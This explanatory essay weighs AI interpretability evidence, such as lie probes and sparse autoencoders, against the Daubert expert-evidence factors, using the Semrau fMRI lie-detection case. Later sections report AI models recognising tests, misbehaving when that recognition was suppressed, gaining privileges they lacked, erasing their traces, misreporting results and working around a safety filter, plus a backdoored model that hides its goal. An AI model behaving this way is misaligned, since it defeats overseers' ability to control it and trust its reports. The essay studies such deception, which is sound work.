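# Judging AI Interpretability Evidence by the Daubert Reliability Factors

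## What is the Daubert test, and what is interpretability evidence?

The Daubert test is the standard US federal judges use to decide whether an expert witness may give an opinion at trial. It is named after the 1993 Supreme Court decision Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals, and its best-known part is a list of five questions about the expert's method, called the Daubert factors. Interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies what happens inside a model as it turns input text into output text. A developer (a company that builds AI models) can offer interpretability results as evidence, for example by measuring a model's internal state to support the claim that the model did not deceive its testers. Most people who have to act on such a claim cannot check the measurement themselves, much as jurors cannot check an expert's methods.

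### How federal courts screen experts

An ordinary witness tells the court what she saw, while an expert gives an opinion on matters outside common knowledge. Because jurors lack that knowledge, they have trouble telling a sound opinion from a confident one. So the trial judge acts as gatekeeper. When the other side objects to an expert, the jury hears the opinion only if the proponent (the party offering the evidence) shows the judge that the method behind it is reliable.

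For most of the twentieth century, judges could leave this question largely to the expert's own profession. In the leading case, Frye v. United States (1923), a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the exclusion of lie detector evidence because the technique lacked "general acceptance" in the scientific community. State and federal courts widely adopted that test, though whose acceptance counts is disputed. The National Academies' *The Admissibility of Expert Testimony* (2025), a chapter of the reference manual on science for federal judges, describes the judge's job under Frye as essentially counting the experts who accept a technique.

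Daubert ended this in the federal courts. The plaintiffs claimed that Bendectin, a drug against nausea in pregnancy, had caused birth defects. Their experts relied on animal studies, analysis of the drug's chemical structure and a reanalysis of epidemiological data. The trial court excluded them because the field did not generally accept these as ways of establishing causation. The Supreme Court unanimously held that Rule 702, the Federal Rule of Evidence on expert testimony, did not make general acceptance the sole test. Judges would have to examine reliability for themselves. Chief Justice Rehnquist dissented on this point, objecting that it turned judges into "amateur scientists". When the case went back to the Ninth Circuit, that court applied the new standard and excluded the experts again. It wrote that it had been given only "the experts' qualifications, their conclusions and their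 assurances of reliability".

In plain words, the five factors are:

1. Testability: can anyone test the technique in a way that could show it to be wrong, and has anyone done so?
2. Peer review: have other specialists had the chance to find its flaws, through review and publication?
3. Error rate: how often does the technique give a wrong answer, or how often might it?
4. Operating standards: do standards and controls govern how people use it, and does anyone maintain them?
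5. General acceptance: how widely does the relevant scientific community accept it?

The Court called the inquiry "flexible", and judges are not supposed to simply tally the factors. A judge may decide that a factor does not suit the discipline, and a method can still be found reliable if it does badly on one of them. The advisory committee's notes to the U.S. Code's *Rule 702* (2023) collect further considerations from later cases. One that will matter for lie detection is whether the expert has accounted for obvious alternative explanations.

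Two later decisions settled questions that Daubert had left open. Under General Electric v. Joiner (1997), a judge may exclude an expert's opinion when the "analytical gap" between the data and the conclusion is too great. Kumho Tire v. Carmichael (1999) extended the judge's gatekeeping from scientists to all experts, including those who rely on trained skill.

The current text of Rule 702 has been in force since 1 December 2023, when an amendment spelled out the proponent's burden. A qualified expert may testify if the proponent shows the court that each of these is "more likely than not" true:

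- (a) the expert's specialised knowledge "will help the trier of fact to understand the evidence" or to settle a disputed fact;
- (b) the testimony rests on "sufficient facts or data";
- (c) it is "the product of reliable principles and methods"; and
- (d) the opinion comes from "a reliable application" of those principles and methods to the case at hand.

The "trier of fact", or fact-finder, is the jury, or the judge in a trial without one. The five factors are not in this text. Judges use them mainly to decide whether a method satisfies (c). Requirement (d) covers how the expert applied the method in this case, since a good method applied carelessly can still produce a worthless opinion.

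According to the committee's notes, the proponent has to persuade the judge that the expert reached the opinion in a reliable way, but not that the opinion is correct. Two experts who contradict each other may therefore both pass, and a lie detector could meet the standard and still be wrong about the answer that matters most.

### What researchers measure inside a model

A language model is a long series of arithmetic operations. Software cuts the text into tokens (words or pieces of words), each token becomes a list of numbers, and the lists pass through a stack of layers, each of which computes new lists from the old ones. These intermediate numbers are called the model's activations. GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model from 2019 that researchers still use for experiments, has 768 of them per token at each of its twelve layers, and current models have far more. Here, h stands for the list of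 activations at one chosen layer and token. Anyone with a copy of the model can record h exactly and as often as they like, but it is hard to know what the numbers mean.

Suppose a developer wants to know whether its model is lying when it gives a certain answer. *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, explains that a model with bad aims might pass its safety evaluations by deceiving the evaluators, then do harm once in use. It argues that a reliable lie detector, run during otherwise comprehensive evaluations, would catch many of those deceptions in time for the developer to act.

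The simplest candidate is a linear probe. The researcher collects a set of answers that she already knows to be lies or honest, runs each through the model and records h. A standard fitting procedure such as logistic regression then finds one weight for every activation (together, the list w) and a constant b, chosen so that

score = w·h + b

comes out high for the lies and low for the honest answers. The product w·h means: multiply each activation by its weight and add up the results. To judge a new answer, the researcher computes its score and compares it with a threshold. Above the threshold, the verdict is "this answer is a lie".

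For an example with three activations instead of thousands, let h = (2, −1, 0.5), w = (0.8, 0.3, −0.4) and b = −0.5. The score is 1.6 − 0.3 − 0.2 − 0.5 = 0.6, so the probe flags the answer as a lie if the threshold is 0 but passes it as honest if the threshold is 1. Lowering the threshold raises the true positive rate, the share of lies flagged, and usually also the false positive rate, the share of honest answers flagged. Because the error rates depend on the threshold, a developer needs to report it along with the probe to describe a usable lie detector.

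The probe's weights pick out whatever separates the two sets of training examples. If every lie in the training set came from a model told to play a con man, the probe may detect role-play rather than deception. The researcher needs ground truth, meaning independent knowledge of which answers were deceptive, which is hard to get. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that a model playing a deceptive character on request may simply be following instructions within a fiction, with no intent to deceive.

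A sparse autoencoder (SAE) starts from the other end, without any labels. It is a second, smaller kind of network that takes h apart and puts it back together. In the common textbook version, an encoder turns h into a much longer list f, in which most entries are zero:

f = ReLU(W₁h + b₁)

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. A decoder then rebuilds the activations from that list, as ĥ = W₂f + b₂. Training adjusts the W's and b's to make the following quantity small:

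‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ|fᵢ|

The squared term penalises bad reconstruction, and the λ term penalises using many entries at once. The result is a large dictionary of directions, called features, only a few of which are needed to reconstruct any one h.

Features are numbered but unnamed after training. A researcher, or another language model, reads the passages on which a feature is most active and writes a label. If, for example, feature 4,127 is most active on passages about swindlers and false alibis, someone might label it "deception". If it is then strongly active while the model gives the suspect answer, the answer may be a lie. But an honest summary of a fraud trial would presumably activate the feature too. Because the label is a reader's interpretation of some examples, more evidence is needed to show that the model is lying and not just processing text about lying.

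A feature may also track nothing at all. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) accepts that features often correspond to concepts people can interpret, but argues that work on automatic labelling has focused on the quality of the explanations and neglected statistical validation. It proposes a filter that compares each feature with a synthetic decoy that has similar statistical properties. The filter keeps only features that clearly outperform their decoys, to limit the share of false discoveries among the features it keeps. A feature that passes should hold up on new data from the same distribution, but passing would not show that a label such as "deception" was right.

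Probes and SAE features both give correlations. A causal intervention goes further: the researcher edits h while the model is running, leaves the prompt alone, and sees what happens to the output. One common edit adds a multiple of some direction to h. Another removes a direction, which for the probe's direction w means replacing h with

h′ = h − ((w·h)/(w·w)) w

In the small example above, this lowers the score from 0.6 to −0.5, below both thresholds. The algebra guarantees that drop, so it is not evidence. The evidence comes from the model's answer. If the model now tells the truth, and removing a random direction of the same size makes no difference, the direction plausibly helps produce the lie. If the model still lies, the probe may have tracked something that accompanies lies without causing them, or the model may have more than one way of producing the same lie.

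Some researchers would count only this stronger kind of result. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) is a philosophical paper on whether a model's statements about itself can ever be evidence. For an interpretability result, it requires researchers to identify a state independently of the statements that state is supposed to explain, and to intervene on it while holding the prompt fixed. The paper calls this an "admissibility criterion", meaning a condition on philosophical argument rather than legal admissibility. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) adopts Ayonrinde and Jaburi's definition, under which a valid mechanistic explanation must concern the network itself, refer to real entities in it, yield testable predictions, and trace a causal chain step by step instead of reporting a statistical correlation.

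A probe score alone doesn't meet that definition, but it may still be good evidence. Doctors rely on a thermometer even though it doesn't explain a fever, because they know how often it is wrong. The Daubert factors can likewise allow evidence that doesn't explain anything, if someone has measured its errors.

### From the courtroom to AI oversight

The roles carry over roughly like this:

| Role | In a federal trial | In AI oversight | With the lie probe |
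|---|---|---|---|
| Proponent | The party that calls the expert | Usually the developer | Offers low probe scores as evidence that the model answered its safety tests honestly |
| Gatekeeper | The trial judge | A regulator, outside assessor or internal review board | Decides whether the scores may count at all |
| Opposing expert | The other side's witness | An independent researcher with access to the model | Tries other lies, other layers and other thresholds |
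| Fact-finder | The jury, or a judge sitting alone | Whoever decides that the model is safe enough to use | Weighs the scores with everything else known about the model |

European law already has something close to the first two roles. As Mahale (2026) describes it in *Explanation Multiplicity*, the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to file technical documentation on how the system reaches its decisions, which a conformity assessment body would have to judge. Mahale then asked, as an opposing expert would, whether two competent analysts using the same system and tool but different defensible settings would file the same statement. The tool was circuit discovery, which searches for the part of a network responsible for one behaviour, in this case GPT-2 small's ability to work out who receives something in a sentence like "John gave a drink to ...". Of 15,840 combinations of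 settings, 7,561 produced a claim, and 73.2% of the pairs of claims Mahale compared disagreed. This is a single-author preprint about one small model, and it did not test probes. Still, a gatekeeper who saw only one of these claims would not know how easily other defensible settings could have produced a different one.

The mapping fits worst for the opposing expert. To check a lie probe, a critic needs the model's activations, and if the weights are secret, only the developer and people it gives access to can record them. Courts have faced a similar problem with TrueAllele, a proprietary program for analysing DNA evidence. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (2026) examined criminal cases involving the program and found that courts had overwhelmingly declined to order disclosure, whether they applied Frye or Daubert. But defendants in those cases at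 least have lawyers who can object. A developer that trains its own probe, accepts the result and then decides on release fills three of the four roles, and there may be nobody to act as the opposing expert.

Applying the Daubert test to interpretability evidence is an analogy. Rule 702 governs testimony in federal court and places no duty on a developer that publishes a safety report. A judge can keep a weak opinion from the jury, but readers of a published claim have already seen it. "More likely than not" is also a threshold for lawsuits, and someone deciding whether to release a dangerous system might reasonably want much stronger evidence that it is safe, and act on much weaker evidence that it is not. The factors are still worth borrowing because they are sensible questions to ask about any method whose results other people must take on trust.

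Interpretability evidence is easy to confuse with the machine-generated evidence that federal rulemakers have been considering. Proposed Rule 707 would apply the standards of Rule 702(a)–(d) to machine-generated evidence that a party offers without an expert, such as an AI diagnostic report in a malpractice suit. It addresses whether an AI system's conclusion about the world is reliable, whereas a lie probe provides evidence about the AI system itself. But a probe is also software that produces a verdict, so such a rule would presumably cover a probe score filed without a witness to explain it. According to the National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, the proposal was open for public comment from August 2025 to February 2026, and in June 2026 the judiciary's Standing Committee sent it back for revision and further study. Baker Botts' *Existing Rules,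 Emerging Changes* (2026) recounts that speakers at expert panels on 15 October 2026 still struggled to separate "AI-generated" conclusions from the ordinary use of software. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the wider project.

No court seems to have ruled on interpretability evidence yet. A limited search, which did not cover court dockets, found no ruling and no published work that applies all five Daubert factors to such evidence. Two related papers discuss Daubert. *Founding The Domain of AI Forensics* (2019) proposed a discipline for investigating failures of AI systems and noted that digital evidence would have to satisfy Daubert. *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* (2026) applies the five factors to watermark detection, the search for hidden marks that identify AI-generated content,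 and identifies the error rate as the critical weakness.

The closest work on interpretability, *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026), rates four families of methods on falsifiability, reproducibility and predictability rather than on the Daubert factors. None of the four meets all three criteria. Probing gets a "yes" for reproducibility and SAEs get a "no", while both get a "maybe" for falsifiability and predictability. Falsifiability is close to Daubert's testability, but the ratings have no separate entry for error rate, peer review, operating standards or general acceptance.

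## Why did the court in United States v. Semrau exclude a brain-scan lie test?

United States v. Semrau is a useful comparison for a lie probe because an expert in that case offered similar evidence from a human brain. The expert used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) lie detection, in which a scanner measures blood oxygen in the brain while a person answers questions, and an analyst uses those measurements to classify the answers as truthful or deceptive. Researchers develop such a test roughly as they would a probe, from activity recorded during known lies and known truths.

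The defendant wanted the jury to hear that a brain scan indicated he was truthful. The trial court excluded the evidence, and the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld that decision. Judge Jane Stranch (2012), in *United States v. Lorne Semrau*, wrote for a unanimous panel that the question was new in every U.S. jurisdiction.

### The charges and the expert

Lorne Semrau had a doctorate in clinical psychology and owned two companies that provided psychiatric care to nursing-home patients in Tennessee and Mississippi. The psychiatrists circled a billing code on a log sheet after each visit, and the companies billed Medicare and Medicaid, the public health insurance programmes, through private insurers. Prosecutors alleged that Semrau had his staff replace the circled code with one that paid more. On 1 July 2003 Medicare cut the Mississippi payment for the usual code from $37 to $23,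 and twenty days later one of his companies began billing there under a code that paid $45. The practice stopped four days after a grand jury subpoena arrived. Semrau also faced charges for billing separately for AIMS tests, which check for involuntary movements. Prosecutors said these tests belonged in the regular monthly visit.

To convict Semrau of healthcare fraud, the prosecution had to prove that he intended to defraud. He said that the codes were confusing and that he had followed advice from an insurer's telephone line. Much of the case depended on what he had believed at the time. In late 2009 his lawyer, J. Houston Gordon, asked Steven Laken to test whether Semrau was telling the truth about that.

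Laken ran Cephos, a Massachusetts company that sold fMRI lie detection and held a patent naming him as the inventor of a version of the method. He had trained in molecular medicine and worked on cancer before he began studying deception around 2003. Cephos tested Semrau and supplied Laken's testimony for free, though he acknowledged that he and the company could profit if courts began to admit such evidence. The court accepted his qualifications, which the prosecution did not dispute, but rejected the method and the way he had used it.

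### Three scans

During each scan, a display showed Semrau a question about the charges and an instruction to lie or tell the truth. One question was whether he had billed the higher code "to cheat or defraud Medicare". By his own account, the truthful answer was no, so when told to lie he would say yes. According to Stanford Law School's *fMRI Lie Detection Fails Its First Hearing on Reliability*, Cephos assumed that lying takes more activity in three particular brain regions. If, within a scan, those regions were less active when Semrau denied the fraud than when he admitted it, Cephos concluded that the denials were true.

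Gordon and Laken together wrote the questions about the charges, called specific incident questions. Laken mixed them with twenty neutral questions, such as "Do you like to swim?", as a baseline for brain activity. He added another twenty control questions, such as "Do you ever gossip?", only to fill the gaps, and left the answers out of the analysis. Semrau practiced on a computer until Laken was satisfied that he understood the instructions.

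Semrau had two scans of roughly sixteen minutes each, with a short break between them, starting at about six in the morning on 30 December 2009. The first was the billing scan, which covered the switch to the higher code, and Laken's analysis classed him as "not deceptive". The second was the AIMS scan, and the analysis classed him as "being deceptive".

Laken gave two reasons for distrusting the deceptive result on the AIMS questions. Semrau had complained of being very tired and of having trouble reading the long questions, and Laken testified that fatigue could affect results after about two scans. He also argued that the method wrongly classed honest people as deceptive so often that a deceptive result meant little. So he shortened the AIMS questions and scanned Semrau again on 12 January 2010. This time the analysis classed Semrau as "not deceptive". Laken's report concluded that Semrau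 was telling the truth about both sets of charges, and described such a finding as "100% accurate in determining truthfulness from a truthful person".

The fatigue explanation also cast doubt on the billing scan, whose result favoured the defence. Semrau had already mentioned some tiredness after that scan, and Laken conceded on cross-examination that its result might be wrong for the same reason.

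### The factors that counted for Semrau

The prosecution asked the court to exclude Laken's testimony. Magistrate Judge Tu Pham heard two days of evidence in May 2010 from Laken and two prosecution experts, Marcus Raichle and the statistician Peter Imrey. Pham's conclusions appear in the US District Court for the Western District of Tennessee's *Amended Report and Recommendation* (2010), which the trial judge adopted in full. The jury convicted Semrau on three counts of healthcare fraud and acquitted him on nearly all the rest, including every AIMS charge.

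On appeal, the Sixth Circuit asked only whether the trial court had abused its discretion, and it could not consider research published after the hearing. Its decision therefore means that the trial court could reasonably exclude the scans on the evidence available in 2010, and it leaves open whether fMRI can detect lies.

Pham counted testability and peer review in Semrau's favour. Researchers could test the theory behind fMRI lie detection, and had done so to some extent in the laboratory. Laken and others had also published their results in peer-reviewed journals. The prosecution did not contest either finding, although it pointed out that most of the supporting research came from Laken.

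Laken's method passed both factors easily. *More on Semrau* (2012), a commentary on the appeal ruling, objected that the court had treated them superficially. A prediction that the moon will turn to green cheese in 2075 is testable, but that gives nobody a reason to believe it now. Publication likewise proves little until someone looks at what the articles found and how other scientists responded. The objection seems right, and the rest of the case supports it. Much of the evidence that Pham later used against fMRI lie detection came from the same published articles, in which Laken's collaborators, and sometimes Laken himself, had described the limits of their work.

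Stranch also had a doubt about testability that Pham's finding had not settled. Testing the method on real lies requires knowing who lied, and Laken himself had raised the problem of how to establish that "real world baseline truth". Only Semrau knew whether his denials were honest. If nobody else could find out, nobody else could check whether the scans had classified him correctly. The same would be true in many of the cases where people most want a lie detector.

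### The factors that counted against him

On the test's error rate, Laken first testified that studies had found accuracy between 86 and 97 percent. On cross-examination he conceded that accuracy had dropped unexpectedly to 71 percent in a 2009 study in which volunteers carried out a staged act of sabotage.

A single accuracy figure also mixes two kinds of mistake, and Laken said that his method had "a huge false positive problem". It classed people who were telling the truth as liars around 60 to 70 percent of the time. In one 2009 study, it recognised only six percent of the truthful people as truthful. Laken's report used that figure differently, stating that a deceptive result in a person who claims to be telling the truth is accurate only six percent of the time. Imrey testified that this was "mathematically, statistically and scientifically incorrect", because the share of honest people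 who pass is not the chance that someone who fails is lying.

The defence had a better argument available. If a test nearly always catches liars but also flags many honest people, passing it is good evidence of honesty, even though failing it means little. Stanford Law School's *Neuroimaging Evidence in Criminal Cases* describes a 2009 mock-crime study whose authors concluded that a scan might help to rule out an innocent suspect, though not to identify a guilty one. But the argument works only if liars fail reliably under the conditions of Semrau's test. Even if volunteers who hide a staged theft for fifty dollars fail every time, that doesn't show how often a man facing prison would pass after years of telling the same story.

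Imrey thought Laken's error rates rested on almost no data, and on circumstances unlike either the real world or Semrau's examination. Pham found the laboratory error rates unclear and the real-world rates unknown. Semrau argued on appeal that Pham had invented the distinction between the laboratory and the real world. Stranch answered that courts had long drawn it for polygraphs and handwriting analysis, and that Laken and his coauthors had drawn it too when they warned that their sabotage experiment did not match the jeopardy people face in real life.

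The court did not have to exclude the test just because its real-world error rate was unknown. Pham cited another court's decision to admit fingerprint analysis without a known error rate. In a footnote, he added that a court might someday admit fMRI lie detection even if nobody could measure its error rate in real cases, provided that testing, standards and acceptance had improved enough. Researchers could extend the testing to older people, for example, even if they might never be able to scan volunteers who faced prison.

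The lack of operating standards also counted against Semrau. Laken had described the protocol he followed, but Pham found that the field had no established standards for real-life examinations. Even if Laken's protocol was good enough, he appeared to have broken it by scanning Semrau again after a deceptive result. None of the studies he relied on had retested a subject in that situation. Pham wondered whether a fourth scan would have indicated deception again.

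Stranch called the procedure a "best two out of three re-test" and found Laken's justification for it particularly troubling. If a high false positive rate is a reason to discard a bad result, it is a reason to discard every bad result, and the examiner can go on testing until the subject passes. Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose a liar has a 20 percent chance of passing any one scan, and that the scans err independently. If the examiner stops at the first pass, the chance that the liar has passed by the nth scan is

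1 − 0.8ⁿ

which is 36 percent after two scans and 49 percent after three. An error rate measured on single scans would no longer describe the test that the examiner was actually running. Repeating a measurement can be perfectly good practice, but the examiner has to decide in advance when to repeat it and how to combine the results. Otherwise the error rate of the whole procedure is unknown.

*More on Semrau* also criticised this part of the appeal ruling. Stranch had written that the lack of real-world testing settled the question of standards too. The commentary pointed out that a laboratory can have a clear protocol for collecting and interpreting data even if its experiments are unrealistic. That is a fair criticism of her wording, but it does not affect Pham's finding about the retest, because the retest departed from protocol in the ordinary sense.

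On general acceptance, Pham quoted researchers who had reason to be optimistic about the technique. Three of Laken's collaborators, two of them scientific advisers to Cephos, had written in 2008 that fMRI was "currently not ready to be used in real-world lie detection". All three had since sent the court affidavits supporting admission of the evidence. Pham gave the affidavits little weight, partly because the prosecution had not been able to question the three researchers, and he noted that even in the affidavits none of them claimed the technique was ready for real use.

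Stranch agreed, and the decisive gap for her was again the lack of research on real lies with real stakes. Nobody at the hearing had presented formal research on how the brain responds when a person may be lying about long-term conduct from years earlier and faces prison if not believed. *More on Semrau* describes the suggestion that only field studies could ever establish acceptance as too strong, but still calls the outcome "difficult to dispute".

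Apart from the Daubert factors, the Sixth Circuit found problems with how Laken had applied the method to Semrau, which is the subject of Rule 702(d). One problem was the retest, and another was Semrau's age. He was sixty-three, and the studies had covered people between eighteen and fifty. Laken had seen no effect of age within that range and assumed there would be none beyond it, but he agreed that the result of applying his technique to a sixty-three-year-old was "unknown". He had plausible-sounding answers to several such objections. Stranch responded that the scientists themselves were uncertain whether these differences mattered, and that jurors would be badly placed to decide.

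### The separate grounds under Rule 403

The court also excluded the scans under Rule 403 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, which lets a judge keep out relevant evidence if the danger of unfair prejudice, or of confusing or misleading the jury, substantially outweighs its value as proof. Evidence that satisfies Rule 702 can still be excluded under Rule 403. Pham gave three grounds, which drew on earlier rulings about polygraphs.

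The prosecution did not know about the test, so it could not suggest questions or watch the procedure. Semrau risked nothing by taking part, and Laken testified that an unfavourable result would never have been disclosed. When only one side knows about a test, that side can disclose only the results it likes, so a favourable result is weaker evidence than it looks, even if the scanner and the analysis worked perfectly.

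The court also excluded the scans because Semrau wanted them only to make the jury believe him. The Sixth Circuit had already held that lie detector results offered only to support a witness's credibility are highly prejudicial when the case depends on credibility. It is the jury's job to decide whom to believe, and jurors may defer to a machine that seems infallible. Semrau cited an earlier Sixth Circuit decision that had admitted DNA evidence while it was still new, but Stranch replied that the decision did not address this problem. Unlike a DNA expert, who gives jurors facts they could not have known, a lie detector expert gives them one more opinion on whether the witness is telling the truth.

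The court's remaining ground was that the result covered Semrau's answers only as a whole. When the prosecutor asked whether Semrau had told the truth on particular questions from the billing scan, Laken said he didn't know, only that Semrau had been truthful "overall". Semrau might have lied on some of the most important questions, and Laken could not say how many lies would have changed the result. He described a man whose scan came out deceptive and who then admitted to lying on one question of twenty, but Laken did not know whether that man had lied on others.

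An overall result of "not deceptive" was of little use to a jury that had to decide dozens of separate charges. Stranch observed that this result was fully consistent with the jury's later finding that Semrau was guilty of a small part of the alleged fraud. The scans also could not show Semrau's state of mind at the time of the alleged conduct. By Laken's account, they could show at most what he believed when he was scanned, six to eight years later.

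The panel's summary of its Rule 403 holding cited doubts about reliability, the prosecution's exclusion from the test, and the lack of an answer on particular charges. Better science could therefore affect the balance under this rule too, as Stranch acknowledged in a footnote. She quoted Laken's remark that he would rather submit to the scanner than to a jury "any day", and accepted that a trial judge might come to agree with him. The court was not at that point, she wrote, but "as science moves forward the balancing of Rule 403 may well lean toward" accepting the value of some newer technology.

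Greely (2012), in *Hot News! 6th Circuit Affirms in US v. Semrau*, called the decision right given what was known at the time, and mentioned problems with how Cephos had used the method in this case. He was not neutral, because he and colleagues at Stanford had given the prosecutor information before the hearing. But *fMRI and Lie Detection*, a February 2016 briefing from the MacArthur Foundation Research Network on Law and Neuroscience, reported that scientific opinion on the value of such evidence had not changed.

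### The same grounds, put to a probe

Each ground in Semrau has a counterpart when a developer offers a probe's scores as evidence that its model was honest:

| Ground in Semrau | Matching question for a probe |
|---|---|
| Testability | Can anyone test the probe on the kind of deception that matters, with independent knowledge of which answers were deceptive? |
| Peer review | What did specialists who had no part in building the probe conclude when they examined it? |
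| Error rate | How often does the probe flag honest answers, and how often does it miss deception that nobody staged for an experiment? |
| Operating standards | Did the developer fix the layer, the threshold and the rule for repeat runs in advance, and did it report every run? |
| General acceptance | Do researchers outside the developer accept the probe for this particular use? |
| Application to this defendant | Did anyone validate the probe on models and conversations like the one in question? |
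| Test without the prosecution's knowledge | Could an independent critic choose some of the test cases, and would the developer have published a bad result? |
| Support for credibility alone | Does the score give the people deciding a fact they can check, or only another opinion that the model is honest? |
| Verdict on the answers as a whole | Does the score apply to the disputed answer itself, or only to a whole set of answers? |

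## What interpretability evidence do developers offer about their models?

Developers already publish evidence of the kind Semrau offered, though no court has asked them for it. They put it in system cards, which describe a model's capabilities, tests and risks, and in separate risk reports. The examples here all come from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, so they show only one developer's practice.

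It helps to distinguish the instrument, the measurement it produced, the inference the developer drew from that measurement, and the decision that the inference informed. In *Semrau*, these were the fMRI scan, the brain activity it recorded, the conclusion that the defendant had told the truth, and the verdict it was meant to influence. Most of the court's doubts were about the inference.

### Where the evidence enters a safety case

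A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The practice comes from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides a safety case into claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "the model cannot carry out this harmful task". Evidence is a test result or other record that establishes a fact, and the argument is the reasoning that leads from the evidence to the claim.

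A developer might claim that a model answered its safety tests honestly and offer a lie probe's low scores on those answers as evidence. The developer would also have to argue that a lie would have produced a high score. Without that argument, the scores don't support the claim, and a judge would look there for an analytical gap.

Lee and colleagues sort the evidence in AI safety cases into seven overlapping families: empirical, mechanistic, comparative, expert-driven, formal methods, field data and model-based. Probe scores and SAE features would be mechanistic evidence. A causal intervention would also be partly empirical, since its result is a change in behaviour. But they also describe the internal mechanisms of large networks as "not interpretable in causal or mechanistic terms", and give this as one reason engineers cannot simply reuse traditional safety cases. If that is roughly right,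 mechanistic evidence will need a lot of support from the other families.

Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) sets out its argument about sabotage in this way, claim by claim. Its April *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) assesses whether a model called Claude Mythos Preview would attempt something harmful and whether the attempt would succeed. Interpretability bears mainly on whether the model would try. Behavioural tests supply most of the evidence on that point, but the model may behave well because it recognises the tests. More tests of the same kind won't resolve this if the model recognises those as well.

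Even long questioning may not reveal a model's hidden goal. *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* describes a model that FAR.AI trained to use the word "incidentally" whenever it answered a physics question. When questioned, the model convincingly denied having this goal unless the questioner supplied a password.

### Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the tests it recognised

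During training, Claude Sonnet 4.5 remarked more and more often that a test scenario looked like a test. Models that make such remarks rarely go on to do anything harmful, so its good test results might not carry over to ordinary use. Discarding the trials with such remarks would solve the problem only if the model always said when it recognised a test. Anthropic therefore examined the model's internal workings before release, which it believed nobody had done before with a frontier model, and reported the investigation in the *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*.

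Researchers trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on the model's middle layer and used it to compare the finished model with a snapshot from early in the later part of training. On scenarios designed to tempt the model into misconduct, several of the ten features whose activity had risen most had labels such as "fake or suspicious content" or "fictional content and entities". Others concerned JavaScript and the colons in data files. For one set of scenarios, the researchers measured the features on the prompts alone, so the model's own remarks about testing could not explain the rise.

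No feature for deception or secrecy turned up among those that had changed. Anthropic reported finding no evidence of sophisticated strategic deception but called these experiments "far from airtight". The caution is deserved because comparing two snapshots shows only what changed between them, so a deception feature equally active in both would not stand out.

The researchers then chose fourteen directions that might represent the idea of being tested, and suppressed each one at every token while the model worked through 100 tempting scenarios. Ten of the directions were SAE features. The other four came from subtracting the model's activations on one prompt, such as "The following is a real scenario", from its activations on another, such as "The following is a fictional scenario".

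Without intervention, the model remarked more than 80 percent of the time that it was being tested, and it misbehaved in none of the scenarios. Suppressing any of the directions made these remarks less common. Suppressing some of the directions also produced misconduct, in at most 8 to 9 percent of scenarios. In one case, the model deleted incriminating files that it would otherwise have left alone. Altering ten random features by the same amount produced no misconduct. The effect depended heavily on the scenarios. It was only a few percent in a set about sabotaging research and zero in a set about financial crime.

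Anthropic inferred that the model's good behaviour depended partly on recognising tests, which is a reason to doubt the tests. The company also drew some reassurance about the model, because the older Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in about 11 percent of the same 100 scenarios with no intervention. It cautioned that the researchers had tuned the intervention's strength by hand, that the intervention may have damaged the model's reasoning in general, and that the directions might have represented both recognising a test and behaving ethically. It also noted that the features only weakly predicted which responses would be misaligned in an earlier snapshot without the intervention.

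The company released the model, calling it very likely one of the most trustworthy systems yet. It based this claim on "the preponderance of the evidence", the legal term for the "more likely than not" standard. It used the interpretability results mainly to argue for more realistic tests.

### Claude Mythos Preview and the cover-ups

By April 2026 Anthropic was also using SAE features to screen transcripts during training. For Mythos Preview it chose features for concepts such as deception, distress and reward hacking (getting a good score without doing the task as intended), then flagged transcripts in which one of these features was about as active as in the top one percent of a comparison set. A Claude-based program grouped the flagged transcripts and removed the groups in which the model was only reading about the concept or writing fiction. Staff read the most worrying of the remaining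 transcripts, so the features were used only to select material for review and didn't have to serve as proof.

The system card relies more on features when it discusses two transcripts from the company's internal use, in which early versions of the model had covered up what they did. In one, the model lacked permission to edit some files. It found a way to run code with privileges it was not supposed to have, and wrote the code to erase its own traces. A comment in the code gave an innocent reason for this, namely to keep later file comparisons clean. But features for strategic manipulation and concealment were active as the model wrote and ran the code.

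Anthropic also used an activation verbalizer, a version of the model trained to describe activations in words. Its description of the same step was "cleanup to avoid detection". The company cautions that a verbalizer can make up details, but considers a concept solidly supported if it keeps recurring in the descriptions.

The other transcript concerned a task whose answer was in database records that the model had been told not to read. One of its searches was too broad and returned the answer anyway. The model submitted that number and widened the stated margin of error to avoid looking suspicious. It had reasoned about this in plain text, so the concealment could be discovered without an SAE. Internally, no worrying features were active when the model wrote the search, but features for cheating became active once the answer appeared. Anthropic inferred that the search was accidental but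 the concealment was deliberate. This is evidence about intent, which Semrau also wanted his scans to provide.

Anthropic interpreted the features differently in another session, where a safety filter blocked a dangerous setting and the model planned a workaround. Features for evasion and secrecy were active again, but the verbalizer's descriptions presented the workaround as legitimate. Anthropic took the features to show that the model was getting around a check, but not that the model represented doing so as wrong. Interventions gave another reason to interpret feature labels cautiously. When researchers amplified a feature for "unsafe and risky code" in a session where the model had been searching for credentials, the model began to refuse and so searched less.

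In the risk update, Anthropic treated Mythos Preview's excessive measures, including occasional cover-ups, as the one important exception to otherwise reassuring findings about the model's behaviour. It said all the severe incidents involved earlier versions, and it rated the overall risk "very low, but higher than for previous models". Anthropic used the model heavily in its own work but offered it only to selected outside customers.

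### Test awareness that the model did not mention

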